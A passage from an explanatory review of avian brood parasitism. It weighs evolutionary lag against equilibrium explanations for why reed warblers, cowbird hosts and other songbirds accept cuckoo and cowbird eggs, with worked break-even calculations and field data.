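# Why cuckoo hosts accept parasitic chicks: evolutionary lag or equilibrium

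## How cuckoos exploit other birds and why acceptance is a puzzle

Brood parasites lay their eggs in another animal's nest and leave the nest's owner, the host, to care for the young. Brood parasitism has evolved independently in seven lineages of birds, according to *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (2025), and the harm to hosts ranges from none to the loss of the whole brood. The common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*) of Europe and Asia is among the most harmful. It is called an evicting parasite because its chick pushes the host's eggs or young out of the nest and grows up alone. Its hosts are small songbirds such as warblers, pipits and wagtails, and many of them raise the cuckoo chick even after it has destroyed their brood.

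Biologists have argued about this since the 1970s. One explanation is that the hosts have not yet evolved a defence. The other is that a defence would harm them more than it helped.

### One nest, from laying to fledging

A female cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reports that she visits a host nest in the late afternoon, while the hosts are still laying their clutch and are more likely to be away. She takes one host egg, lays her own in its place and leaves, all in under ten seconds. Birds that raise their own young take 20 minutes or more to lay an egg.

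Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*, filmed cuckoos at the nests of Oriental reed warblers in China. Visits lasted about five seconds when the nest held eggs and eight when it was empty. Laying quickly makes sense because hosts attack cuckoos at the nest and occasionally kill one. It is harder to explain why the cuckoo removes a host egg. Davies and Michael Brooke found in experiments that hosts do not react to an extra egg, which is evidence against the idea that the cuckoo removes one to keep the number the same. Wang and colleagues suspect that biting something helps the cuckoo lay quickly, and that carrying the egg off is a by-product. Cuckoos that bit a blue stick instead of an egg laid just as fast.

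The cuckoo's egg then hatches first, because it needs about a day less incubation than the host's. *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution* (Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi, 1995) reports 12 days for the cuckoo and 13 for its great reed warbler hosts in central Japan. The naked, blind hatchling balances an egg in the small of its back, walks up the side of the nest and tips the egg over the rim, as a researcher explains in The Naked Scientists' *Crafty cuckoos in coevolution arms race*. It repeats this until the nest is empty. Davies says it starts a few hours after hatching. *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks* (Anderson, Moskát and colleagues, 2009) gives two days as the average in great reed warbler nests, with the urge usually gone by day five.

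A female cuckoo could throw out the whole clutch herself, but hosts usually abandon a nest that holds only a single foreign egg. Most of the clutch therefore has to stay until the cuckoo hatches, and the blind hatchling evicts it. Eviction is hard work, but its effect on the chick's weight is temporary. Anderson and colleagues emptied 17 nests in Hungary so that the cuckoo had nothing to evict, and left the eggs in 21 others. At six to eight days old, the chicks that had evicted eggs were nearly 5 grams lighter. The difference had vanished by the time they left the nest, at around 85 grams.

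The hosts then feed the cuckoo chick for about 20 days in the nest and for another two weeks after it leaves. Davies notes that in that time the chick can reach six times their own weight. A young great reed warbler, by comparison, leaves the nest at 10 to 13 days. The hosts therefore lose both their own brood and weeks in which they might have started another.

### Good judges of eggs, poor judges of chicks

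Acceptance is puzzling partly because many songbirds can tell one egg from another. Lotem and colleagues painted great reed warbler eggs with a thin, half-transparent brown that left the natural markings visible, put one in each of a series of nests, and found that the owners ejected these eggs at a high rate. (This report uses "ejection" for removal by the host parent and "eviction" for removal by the cuckoo chick.) Some females even ejected eggs of their own species that differed from their clutch no more than eggs within another female's clutch may differ from each other. The African cuckoo lays nearly perfect copies of the eggs of its host, a drongo, yet simulations in *When perfection isn't enough* (2023) predict that drongos reject 93.7% of them.

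A young common cuckoo has a brighter, redder mouth than the host's nestlings and soon dwarfs them. Yet Davies wrote in 1999 that even hosts that reject unlike eggs never reject the cuckoo chick. In *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, Lotem (1993) argued that this contrast between fine discrimination of eggs and apparent indifference to chicks most needed explaining. A few hosts of other cuckoo species, including Australia's superb fairy-wrens and gerygones, do reject parasitic chicks, so songbirds in general are not incapable of it.

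Some hosts also accept eggs that look nothing like their own. The dunnock, a favourite host in Britain, lays plain turquoise eggs, while the cuckoo's egg in its nest is pale brown and densely spotted. Dunnocks do not reject the cuckoo's egg, although cuckoos parasitise them about as often as they parasitise species that have evolved rejection. Far less research has gone into what happens after hatching than into eggs, as *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026) points out, so arguments about chicks often have to rely on arguments about eggs.

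### The arms race and the two forms of lag

Evolutionary lag is the explanation that rejection would benefit hosts but has not yet evolved or spread. It is usually presented as part of an arms race. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, described how an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection on another, whose counter-adaptation then changes the selection on the first. For cuckoos, the sequence starts with hosts that accept everything. Parasitism favours hosts that reject odd eggs, and rejection favours cuckoos whose eggs mimic the host's. Good mimicry then favours hosts that can detect smaller differences.

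There is decent evidence that something like this happened. Songbirds that cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes or feed their young on seeds, rarely reject a strange egg, so rejection looks like a response to cuckoos rather than a general habit of keeping the nest tidy. Davies also reports that cuckoo strains specialising on discriminating hosts lay eggs that match the host's reasonably well, while the strain that uses the undiscriminating dunnock lays eggs that do not resemble the dunnock's.

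Selection is also stronger on cuckoos than on hosts, because every cuckoo alive descends from an unbroken line of chicks that hosts raised, while many hosts descend from birds that never met a cuckoo, or that met one and bred successfully the next time. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle: the lineage under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. They thought the arms-race idea might help explain why hosts are so good at recognizing cuckoo eggs and so bad at recognizing cuckoo nestlings. But an arms race need not leave hosts permanently behind. Dawkins and Krebs also listed a possible ending in which both sides reach a local optimum, which is close to what the equilibrium explanation proposes.

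Hosts may fail to evolve rejection for two reasons, the first of which is a lack of genetic variation. Rothstein (1975), in *An experimental and teleonomic investigation of avian brood parasitism*, placed cowbird eggs, nearly all of them artificial, in 640 nests of North American birds. Most species accepted them, even though accepting cowbird eggs is evidently harmful. No trait he examined cleanly separated accepting species from rejecting ones, so he fell back on chance as the explanation. The genetic variation that selection needs may not have arisen yet in the accepting species. Ejection is hard to evolve because a bird gains nothing by partly removing an egg. If the behaviour needs several genes, selection cannot begin to favour them until a single bird carries the full set.

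The other obstacle is slow selection, which Davies and Brooke stressed for the cuckoo's hosts. Some birds already reject, but the behaviour is still spreading. How long that takes depends heavily on the parasitism rate, *p*, which is the share of host nests that contain a parasite's egg or chick. Suppose that rejection does the host no harm and always saves the brood, that parasitised accepters raise no young, and that young birds inherit the behaviour from one parent. The ratio of rejecters to accepters then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*) each generation. To go from one rejecter in 10,000 birds to 99 in 100, that ratio has to grow about a million-fold. This takes about 20 generations at a parasitism rate of 50% and about 270 at 5%.

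For a small songbird, 270 generations take only a few centuries, which is a short lag for a host that cuckoos have used for far longer. In practice, though, rejection has drawbacks that reduce its advantage, and the smaller the advantage, the longer rejection takes to spread. Slow selection is therefore most plausible where rejection barely benefits the host, and there it differs little from the view that rejection has no net benefit.

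The two forms of lag should also produce different patterns across species. If the genes for rejection are missing, a species should accept nearly always until they appear, then quickly shift to rejecting nearly always, especially under heavy parasitism. If selection is slow, a survey should find many species with intermediate rejection rates. Takasu (1999), in *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites*, reports that cowbird hosts fall into two distinct groups, whereas cuckoo hosts span the whole range from 0 to 100% rejection. This contrast could reflect a different form of lag in each set of hosts, but Takasu's own models produce a similar contrast without any lag, because cowbirds use many host species and each strain of cuckoo concentrates on one.

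### Equilibrium and the two kinds of recognition error

Under the evolutionary equilibrium hypothesis, acceptance persists because rejection, on balance, does not increase a host's reproductive success. Amotz Zahavi suggested in 1979 that parasites might remove the benefit of rejection by destroying the broods of hosts that tried it. For a decade, few researchers accepted the general idea, mostly because there was little evidence for it. Then Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, reported that the great reed warblers that accepted cuckoo eggs were mainly younger females. This makes much more sense if young birds are still learning what their own eggs look like, and benefit from tolerating an odd one while they learn, than if accepters simply lack the gene for rejection.

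Hosts are tolerant because they can make two recognition errors when inspecting a clutch, rejecting an egg of their own or keeping the cuckoo's. As long as the eggs and the bird's eyesight stay the same, fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other. One of a female's own eggs may be darker than the rest, and a well-matched cuckoo egg may stand out no more than that one does. If she ejects every egg that differs from what she expects by more than some threshold, lowering the threshold removes more cuckoo eggs but also more of her own. Raising it enough to keep all her own eggs means keeping more of the cuckoo's.

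Hosts can reduce both errors at once only if the eggs become easier to tell apart. Cuckoo mimicry makes them harder to distinguish, but hosts can counter it by evolving eggs that look alike within a clutch and differ between females. Drongo eggs have such individual signatures, and when the simulation in *When perfection isn't enough* gave all drongos the same type of egg, predicted rejection fell from 93.7% to 35.9%.

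The best cut-off depends on how common cuckoos are. If they lay in one nest in 20, a readiness to reject can only do harm in the other 19. There is therefore a break-even parasitism rate, above which hosts do better to reject and below which they do better to accept. Takasu distinguishes between the harm a host does by mistaking its own egg for a cuckoo's and the damage it may do to its own eggs while ejecting the right one. Both count against rejection, but the second arises only when a bird tries to eject an egg.

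Takasu's model also shows how a population could settle at the break-even point without any lag. If all hosts are accepters at first, cuckoos do well, parasitism becomes heavy, and rejecters spread. As they spread, fewer nests produce cuckoos and the cuckoo population shrinks, until parasitism falls to the level at which rejecters and accepters raise equal numbers of young. If it falls further, accepters do better and increase again. The result is a stable mixture of the two, which an observer could easily mistake for a population where rejection is still spreading.

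Rejecting a cuckoo chick seems less worthwhile than rejecting a cuckoo egg. Ejecting the egg saves the rest of the clutch. Once the cuckoo chick has cleared the nest, rejecting it saves the parent only time, which is useful only if the parent can breed again. A parent that makes a mistake could also lose healthy young of its own. Rothstein supported the lag hypothesis, but he agreed with earlier writers that refusing to feed a nestling would be hard to evolve, because responding to a begging mouth is so valuable to a parent. That is closer to an equilibrium argument than to a lag argument. Lotem added the danger of misimprinting, in which a parent learns the parasite's appearance as that of its own young.

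### What each explanation predicts

If lag explains acceptance, species with a long history of parasitism should reject more than species that met the parasite recently, and their defences should be better suited to the harm it does them. On the equilibrium view, history stops mattering once a host has had time to adapt, and rejection should then depend on the parasitism rate, how much the host loses by rejecting eggs and how well the parasite's egg matches its own. Lotem and colleagues accept that lag is likely where cuckoo and host have only recently met, so an old host that still accepts is a better test of the two explanations. However, it can be hard to tell which hosts are new. Cuckoos had been in the Japanese study area for only about 30 years, yet the great reed warblers there already rejected 61.5% of cuckoo eggs. They had probably kept the habit from an earlier encounter or acquired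 it by interbreeding with birds from elsewhere.

Changes over time are harder to interpret. If rejection is still spreading, it should become more common over the generations even while parasitism stays the same. At equilibrium, it should hold steady or rise and fall with parasitism. But individual birds can also change their behavior without any genetic change in the population, which is called plasticity. When rejection climbs within ten years of a rise in parasitism, the population may have changed genetically, or birds with the same genes may have become warier.

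The most direct test is to compare the costs and benefits of rejection. Acceptance reflects lag if rejection would measurably leave hosts with more young, and equilibrium if the costs of rejection match or exceed its benefits. In practice, both explanations are hard to refute. Rothstein held that lag is a legitimate tentative explanation once researchers have tested and eliminated the reasonable adaptive ones, which makes it the default when those fail. A defender of equilibrium can nearly always point to a cost that nobody has measured, and some of the most likely costs are hard to see because they are occasional mistakes in nests that no cuckoo visited. A claim of equilibrium deserves much more weight when someone has observed the cost.

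The last test is whether hosts stop rejecting eggs when parasitism falls. If rejection can harm a host's own breeding, it should decline once cuckoos become scarce, within a few years where the behaviour is plastic and over many generations where it is genetic. If rejection does almost no harm, as the simplest lag account assumes, hosts that have acquired it have no reason to lose it. *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* (2023) describes three species that suffer little parasitism and still reject foreign eggs strongly. This is weak evidence against equilibrium, because the foreign eggs looked nothing like the buntings' own and a bird that ejected them ran little risk of a mistake. The predicted decline applies only where the parasite's egg is similar enough for hosts to confuse it with their own.

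## Reed warblers and cuckoo eggs: when rejection costs more than it saves

The reed warbler (*Acrocephalus scirpaceus*) is a small marshland songbird and one of the cuckoo's regular hosts in England. The cuckoos that specialise on it lay a green, speckled egg much like the warbler's. Biologists have studied the two species since 1985 on Wicken Fen, a wetland in Cambridgeshire, and have tried to measure what a warbler gains and loses by rejecting eggs.

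Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996), in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism*, estimated that reed warblers benefit from rejecting well-matched eggs only when the parasitism rate is above a threshold of 19–41%. The average rate in Britain is about 6%. If their estimate is right, most British reed warblers do better to accept a well-matched cuckoo egg than to try to get rid of it, and evolutionary lag is not needed to explain why they accept it.

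### The calculation, line by line

Davies set out the arithmetic behind the 19% figure in the 1999 review, comparing how many host eggs survive when birds accept every egg with how many survive when they try to reject foreign ones.

An accepter whose nest has no cuckoo egg keeps its whole clutch, which averages four eggs. If a cuckoo has laid in the nest, the accepter raises none of its own young, because the cuckoo chick evicts the rest of the clutch.

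A rejecter with a cuckoo egg starts with three eggs of its own, since the cuckoo took one. In 30% of rejections, the bird removes its own eggs and keeps the cuckoo's, so none of its own survive. In the other 70%, it ejects the right egg but cracks an average of 0.5 of its own, which leaves 2.5. On average, (0.7 × 2.5) + (0.3 × 0) = 1.75 of a rejecter's own eggs survive.

If a rejecter's nest has no cuckoo egg, it can only lose by rejecting an egg. Davies and his co-authors assumed that it makes this mistake in the same 30% of cases. Birds that did so lost an average of 1.2 of their own eggs, which leaves 2.8 from a clutch of four. The average payoff is therefore (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8), or about 3.6 eggs.

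| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Tries to reject | 3.64 | 1.75 |

Neither policy is better in both columns, so the choice depends on how often each situation arises. Let *C* be what rejection costs in an unparasitised nest (4 − 3.64 = 0.36 eggs) and *B* what it gains in a parasitised one (1.75 − 0 = 1.75 eggs). At a parasitism rate *p*, rejection pays if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. The two are equal when

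*p* = *C* / (*C* + *B*).

With the rounded payoff of 3.6, *C* is 0.4 and the break-even rate is 0.4/2.15, or 19%. The unrounded 3.64 gives 0.36/2.11, or 17%. Both rates are well above the British average.

The result depends much more on the error rate than on rounding. Errors count twice, because a bird that errs more often loses more in unparasitised nests and also saves fewer parasitised ones. If the error rate changes in both kinds of nest and everything else stays the same, the formula gives:

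| Error rate | *C* (eggs) | *B* (eggs) | Break-even parasitism rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (half) | 0.18 | 2.13 | 8% |
| 30% | 0.36 | 1.75 | 17% |
| 60% (double) | 0.72 | 1.00 | 42% |

Cracked eggs matter far less. If the warblers never damaged their own eggs while ejecting the cuckoo's, the break-even rate would fall only from 17% to 15%.

The weak point in the calculation is the assumption that warblers make as many mistakes in unparasitised nests as in parasitised ones. If they still made mistakes in 30% of parasitised nests but in only 5% of the others, *C* would drop to 0.06 eggs and the break-even rate to about 3%, and the average British reed warbler should reject cuckoo eggs. The calculation also leaves out the time lost in raising a cuckoo, so the true benefit of rejection is probably somewhat larger than 1.75 eggs.

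Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, used a similar model to calculate how often a bird can reject its own eggs by mistake before acceptance becomes the better strategy. Reed warblers on Wicken Fen rejected only 19% of real cuckoo eggs, so in this model a bird that tries to reject usually fails, and *B* is only about 0.5 eggs. At a parasitism rate of 1%, acceptance is better for any bird that loses one of its own eggs by mistake in more than about 0.5% of unparasitised nests. At 6%, the same formula gives a limit of about 3%.

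### Where to draw the line

A bird's error rate depends partly on how odd an egg has to look before the bird rejects it. Hudson Reeve developed the theory of such thresholds in 1989 for animals that have to tell members of their own species apart, such as nest-mates from strangers. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) reviews how biologists have since applied it to eggs.

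Each egg can be scored by how much it differs from the host's idea of its own eggs. The host's eggs cluster at low scores and cuckoo eggs at higher ones. Mimicry brings the two clusters closer until they overlap, and any cut-off for rejection will then make the host reject some of its own eggs, accept some cuckoo eggs, or both.

In the worked example, the best cut-off for ejecting an egg depends strongly on the parasitism rate, *p*. Suppose the oddest egg in the clutch is of a kind found *k* times as often in parasitised nests as in unparasitised ones. Ejecting it saves 2.5 eggs if it is a cuckoo's and loses 1.2 if it is not, so ejection is worthwhile when *k* × *p* × 2.5 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 1.2. At a parasitism rate of 22%, *k* has to be only about 1.7, but at 6% it has to be 7.5, and at 1% nearly 50. A warbler may therefore do better to eject an egg in a year when parasitism is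 common but keep an identical egg in a year when it is rare.

Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem (1999), in *How to detect a cuckoo egg*, built a fuller model along these lines that includes how females learn what their own eggs look like. It predicts more rejection as parasitism rises and as mimicry gets worse. Less obviously, it predicts that hosts should throw out their own eggs mainly when mimicry is intermediate. If the cuckoo's egg is a poor match, its appearance barely overlaps with the range of the host's own eggs, so mistakes are rare. If the match is nearly perfect, hosts should rarely reject eggs, because no cut-off catches enough cuckoo eggs to make up for the host eggs lost by mistake.

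Some hosts seem to respond to how an egg's color differs from that of their own eggs, not just how much. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe experiments in which thrushes rejected eggs that were browner than their own but tolerated eggs that differed as much in the blue-green direction. Great reed warblers and common redstarts, both cuckoo hosts, appear to follow similar rules. Such a bird may accept an egg that looks obviously foreign to a person, so its acceptance is not good evidence that it treats all foreign eggs alike.

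### Model eggs and a stuffed cuckoo

Under the break-even calculation, a warbler that has seen no cuckoo should act on the average risk and accept, while one that has just seen a cuckoo at its nest should be much more likely to reject. Experimenters can test this prediction in the field.

Davies and Brooke tested this with model eggs at fenland sites where the parasitism rate was 22% in 1985 and 9% in 1986, usually but not always below the estimated threshold. With no cuckoo in sight, the warblers accepted 97% of the mimetic models. According to Davies, rejection rose to 56% when the experimenters first put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline*, give a lower figure for the same years. They report rejection by 9 of 23 pairs (39%) after a cuckoo was presented, compared with 1 of 25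 without one. The effect is large by either figure, but the evidence comes from a few dozen nests.

Roughly half of the pairs that saw a stuffed cuckoo on their nest accepted the egg, more than the calculation implies. Davies points out that a cuckoo at the nest is not a sure sign of parasitism, because cuckoos sometimes visit only to inspect. But a sighting would only have to mean a 17–19% chance of a cuckoo egg for rejection to be the better choice. The warblers may have judged the risk to be lower than that, or may not have taken the stuffed bird for a cuckoo. Davies concedes that a proper quantitative test has to wait until someone knows how the warblers estimate risk.

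### The decline at Wicken Fen

The decline of cuckoos across England provided a longer, unplanned test. On Wicken Fen, cuckoos parasitised 24% of reed warbler nests in 1985 and 1% in 2012, while the number of warblers hardly changed. Thorogood and Davies compared experiments from the start, middle and end of this period, all of which used the same kinds of resin egg. Some eggs were plain blue, or pale grey with brown spots, unlike anything a reed warbler lays. Others were green and speckled like the warbler's own.

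In 1985–86 the warblers rejected 31 of 42 non-mimetic eggs, or about 75%. In 1997 they rejected 32 of 126 (25%), and in 2012 they rejected 11 of 59 (19%). The share of pairs that mobbed a cuckoo at the nest also fell, from 96% in the 1980s to less than half in 2012. They mobbed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not become less aggressive in general.

Natural selection could hardly have caused the first drop in rejection, from 75% to 25% in 12 years. Suppose that cuckoos had disappeared in 1985 and that young birds inherit the behaviour from one parent. With the figures from the worked example, rejecters would raise 3.64 young for every 4 that accepters raised, so the ratio of rejecters to accepters would shrink by 9% a generation. Even if every bird were replaced each year, the rejection rate would still be about 49% after 12 years. The actual change due to selection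 would have been slower, because some adults live longer than a year and some cuckoos remained. Brooke, Davies and David Noble reached the same conclusion with a more detailed genetic model.

Plasticity can work much faster, and there is some direct evidence for it. Across 201 nests, the warblers were more likely to reject a non-mimetic egg if the local parasitism rate was high in the few days when they were laying. The differences within a single year were as large as the change over three decades, and a population could not evolve that much and revert between May and July. But when Thorogood and Davies analysed 1985–86 alone, the relationship was similar but no longer statistically significant. Rejection also falls as the season goes on, which could be a response to declining parasitism, but could also be because early breeders tend to be older and have more time to build another nest if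 they desert.

By 1997, seeing a cuckoo no longer affected how often the warblers rejected mimetic eggs. They rejected 5 of 30 after seeing a cuckoo and 6 of 39 without seeing one. Thorogood and Davies suggest that many birds no longer recognised cuckoos as a threat. If so, the warblers' ability to adjust their rejection depends on experience with cuckoos, and a population that has lost that experience may respond badly when cuckoos first return.

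The decline in rejection at Wicken Fen is awkward for the theory because it involved eggs that look nothing like a reed warbler's, for which recognition errors should be least likely. In 8 of 17 ejections in 1985–86, the warblers lost at least one of their own eggs. But a bird that knows it has a cuckoo egg should accept that loss however rare cuckoos are, because otherwise it will lose the whole clutch. The decline makes sense only if the warblers are unsure whether even a very odd egg is foreign, or are unwilling to work hard at removing it.

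### Birds that recognise an egg and keep it

Lindholm found that reed warblers at two Welsh reed beds and a site in England were more tolerant of non-mimetic model eggs than those on Wicken Fen. Cuckoos had parasitised none of the 448 nests recorded at the Welsh sites, and the parasitism rate at the English site was 0.3%. Young reed warblers settle an average of nearly 50 kilometres from where they hatched, so these populations exchange genes and probably do not differ much in inherited behaviour.

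The tolerant birds did notice the eggs. Lindholm watched some of them peck a model up to 100 times in half an hour and then incubate it. On Wicken Fen, birds that pecked a model egg usually got rid of it, but at the sites with little or no parasitism they kept it about half the time. The models were made of resin, which a bird cannot pierce, so they were hard to remove. When Lindholm instead painted one of the warblers' own eggs brown, birds at Llangorse Lake in Wales rejected it more often than the models, and about as often as birds on Wicken Fen did.

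This supports plasticity but complicates the explanation based on recognition errors. If warblers at sites without cuckoos had simply moved their cut-off to avoid throwing out their own eggs, they should have tolerated the brown egg too, unless it was odd enough to be rejected under any reasonable cut-off. The sites seem to differ at least partly in how much effort a bird will put into removing a suspicious egg.

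Placing a stuffed cuckoo at the nest did not make the tolerant reed warblers at Llangorse Lake reject eggs, even after Lindholm had spent the early season displaying another in the reeds and playing cuckoo calls. Lindholm also moved 35 warblers from Wicken Fen to the lake to see whether they would become tolerant, but only two were found at nests. Both pairs accepted a model egg, which is consistent with plasticity, but two pairs are far too few to be conclusive.

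### New experiments on other hosts

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested other species, with mixed results. The clearest case of adjustment is in grey bushchats in China, where cuckoos parasitise 13–26% of nests. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, only 1 of 18 bushchats rejected a blue model egg, but 6 of 11 others rejected it after they had just rejected a white finch egg. A movable cut-off predicts this result, because a bird that has found one foreign egg has good reason to suspect another. However, the second group was given the blue egg later in incubation, after more time to learn their clutch, and the experiment had no group that was given only the blue egg at that stage.

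Daurian redstarts, like the birds Lindholm studied, do not always reject an egg they recognise as foreign. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, filmed 96 females before and after adding a model cuckoo egg. In the hour afterwards, the females inspected their clutch 15 times on average, up from 9. Those that inspected more often were more likely to peck the foreign egg, which the researchers took as a sign of recognition, but no more likely to eject it. Some of the link with pecking may be automatic, since a bird that looks more often has more chances to peck. The risk of parasitism seems to affect whether a female ejects an egg she has recognised. In earlier work on the species, every female that recognised the egg ejected it when cuckoos were a threat, but half kept it when there was no risk.

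Other hosts do not adjust their rejection to the risk of parasitism. Jiang, Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection*, added quail eggs to the nests of azure-winged magpies in north-eastern China. The magpies rejected 13 of 16 before cuckoos arrived and 15 of 15 afterwards. With only three acceptances, the study could not have detected a modest change. A quail egg is also easy to tell from a magpie's, so a magpie would gain little by rejecting fewer of them when cuckoos are away.

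Green-backed tits do change how they respond to foreign eggs, but apparently for a reason unrelated to cuckoos. Ye and Yang (2026), in *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, found that the tits accepted every foreign egg during laying, when most parasitism happens, but rejected 15 of 16 once incubation began. While laying, the tits cover their eggs with nest material, probably to hide them from predators, and so cannot see them. They showed no seasonal change, and nobody has recorded a cuckoo parasitising them. Since the tits keep rejecting eggs at this rate without any known parasitism, rejection probably does them very little harm.

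### Do hosts make enough mistakes?

The case for equilibrium still depends on the cost of recognition errors in nests that no cuckoo has visited. Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues (2016) tried to measure this cost in *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*. They checked unparasitised nests of seven European species daily from nest building to the sixth day of incubation, marked the eggs, and counted the nests that lost a single egg. They treated every such loss as a recognition error.

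Their formula is a special case of *C*/(*C* + *B*). If rejecters always find the cuckoo's egg and lose an average of *C* eggs by mistake, the break-even rate for an evicting parasite is *C* divided by one less than the clutch size. Only rejecters make these mistakes, so if half of the birds are rejecters, each must lose twice the population average. Nobody knows the share of rejecters, so Stokke and colleagues tried 100%, 50%, 25% and the share that rejected non-mimetic eggs in experiments. The ranges below cover all four.

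| Population | Eggs lost / nests | Break-even rate | Actual parasitism rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great reed warbler, Hungary | 4 / 54 | 1.9–7.7% | 59.4% |
| Great reed warbler, Spain | 6 / 86 | 1.9–7.7% | 12.1% |
| Reed warbler, Spain | 17 / 229 | 2.9–23.3% | 2.0% |
| Marsh warbler, Bulgaria | 1 / 157 | 0.2–0.7% | 28.3% |
| Olivaceous warbler, Bulgaria | 1 / 113 | 0.3–1.2% | 26.6% |
| Corn bunting, Bulgaria | 1 / 118 | 0.2–0.9% | 14.6% |
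| Chaffinch, Norway | 0 / 38 | 0% | 0% |
| Brambling, Norway | 0 / 57 | 0% | 0% |

In five of the eight populations, parasitism is far above the level at which mistakes would cancel out the benefit of rejection. No errors were recorded in the two Norwegian finches, but 38 and 57 nests are too few to rule out an error rate of a few per cent. Most of these birds reject non-mimetic eggs at high rates, as expected. The exception is the corn bunting, which rejects only 57% despite heavy parasitism. Recognition errors cannot explain this low rate, but evolutionary lag might, or an inflow of birds from places with fewer cuckoos.

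These figures probably overstate the errors. Eggs also disappear because a parent jostles them out or a predator takes one, and in one study cuckoos robbed 12% of reed warbler nests without laying in them. The figures could also miss some errors, because the researchers left out nests that lost several eggs at once and their method would not detect a bird that deserted its own clutch by mistake. Including the few excluded nests would not change the conclusion, however. Zheng and colleagues' film also suggests that errors are rarer than the figures imply, since they never saw a redstart peck at her own eggs.

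The Spanish reed warblers are the only population in which parasitism is below all four break-even estimates. They lost about 0.07 eggs per nest, a fifth of the 0.36 in the worked example. If every bird is a rejecter, putting 0.07 into that example lowers the break-even rate from 17% to 4%, which would make acceptance a mistake for the average reed warbler in Britain. If only one bird in eight is a rejecter, each rejecter loses about 0.6 eggs and the break-even rate rises to 25%. The whole comparison therefore depends on the one-in-eight figure, which comes from only 16 experimental nests, and the warblers rejected the egg in two of them.

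Another reason the low losses do not refute the equilibrium explanation for reed warblers is that they reflect the cut-offs the birds use now. A warbler that tolerates mildly odd eggs makes few mistakes, but it would make more if it became strict enough to catch a good mimic. However, a warbler that has seen a cuckoo should become stricter and so lose more of its own eggs. Stokke and colleagues cite an experiment by Miroslav Čapek and others in which repeated sightings of a cuckoo did not have this effect.

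Recognition errors therefore look too rare to explain why a heavily parasitised host would accept an egg unlike its own. They may well be common enough to explain acceptance by reed warblers when cuckoo eggs match well and only a few per cent of nests are parasitised, but the 30% error rate in unparasitised nests remains an assumption. Stokke and colleagues recommend filming nests continuously to find out whether the owners remove the eggs that disappear.

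## Cowbird hosts: the case for evolutionary lag

The brown-headed cowbird (*Molothrus ater*) lays in the nests of almost every songbird it lives alongside. Many North American songbirds accept its eggs even where parasitism is heavy and the eggs look nothing like their own. Recognition errors seem too rare to explain this acceptance. Many of these species have met cowbirds in large numbers only in the last two or three centuries, so they are the hosts in which evolutionary lag is most likely to explain it.

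### How cowbirds reached new hosts

Cowbirds feed on short grass or bare ground, preferably among large grazing animals. Before European settlers cleared the forests, such land was widespread only on the Great Plains and in the Great Basin to their west. Rothstein (1994), in *The Cowbird's Invasion of the Far West*, dates the cowbird's increase in the East to the mid- to late 1700s. In the far West it began around 1900. Cowbirds reached the San Francisco Bay area by 1922 and the coast of British Columbia in 1955, advancing 20–35 km a year through California and more than 70 km a year farther north.

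Parasitism helped cowbirds spread. A female doesn't feed her young, so she can breed in one place and eat in another. In California's Sierra Nevada, cowbirds fly up to 6.7 km between the woods where they lay in the morning and the horse corrals and pastures where they feed in the afternoon. A female also lays 30 to 40 eggs or more in a season. Between 1988 and 1992, North American bird censuses recorded breeding cowbirds at about 60% of sites, a higher share than for any other species.

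Some of the "new" hosts, however, may have had light contact with cowbirds for a long time. Rothstein suspects that a few cowbirds always lived in the East, since the first colonists found other grassland birds there. *Multiple Parasitism of the Red-winged Blackbird* (Ward, Lindholm and Smith 1996) cites evidence that cowbirds lived in the Great Basin, Arizona and New Mexico long before the cattle herds of the last 150 years. Light parasitism selects only weakly for rejection, though.

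### What hosts lose by accepting

A cowbird chick does not evict its nest-mates, so the harm it does varies widely. Red-winged blackbirds are slightly larger than cowbirds and hatch about as early, and many of their young survive alongside a cowbird chick. Eastern phoebes incubate for 15 or 16 days, so a cowbird chick hatches well before their own. Rothstein found that once a cowbird hatches in a phoebe nest, the phoebe's young have virtually no chance of surviving. In British Columbia's Okanagan Valley, Ward and his colleagues report that cowbirds parasitised 50–79% of warbling vireo nests and that no young vireos survived in those nests.

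Rothstein's experiments with cowbird eggs showed a wide gap between accepting and rejecting species. Among the rejecting species, at least 88% of pairs rejected the egg. Among the accepting species, no more than 42% did, and usually far fewer. Phoebes, for example, rejected 3 of 50. Rothstein took the gap as a sign that rejection spreads quickly once the genes for it appear.

A simple calculation supports him for the worst-affected hosts. If we again assume that rejection has no drawbacks and saves the whole brood, rejecters at the vireos' parasitism rates would increase from one bird in 10,000 to 99 in 100 within 9 to 20 generations. For a host that loses half its brood in 20% of nests, the same change would take about 130 generations, nearly as long as cowbirds have been common in the East. Slow selection could therefore explain acceptance in a lightly harmed host, but not in the vireos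 unless cowbirds have only just become a serious problem for them. More probably, the vireos lack the genetic variation needed for rejection to evolve, or something makes rejection much less useful than it seems.

### Small bills and thick shells

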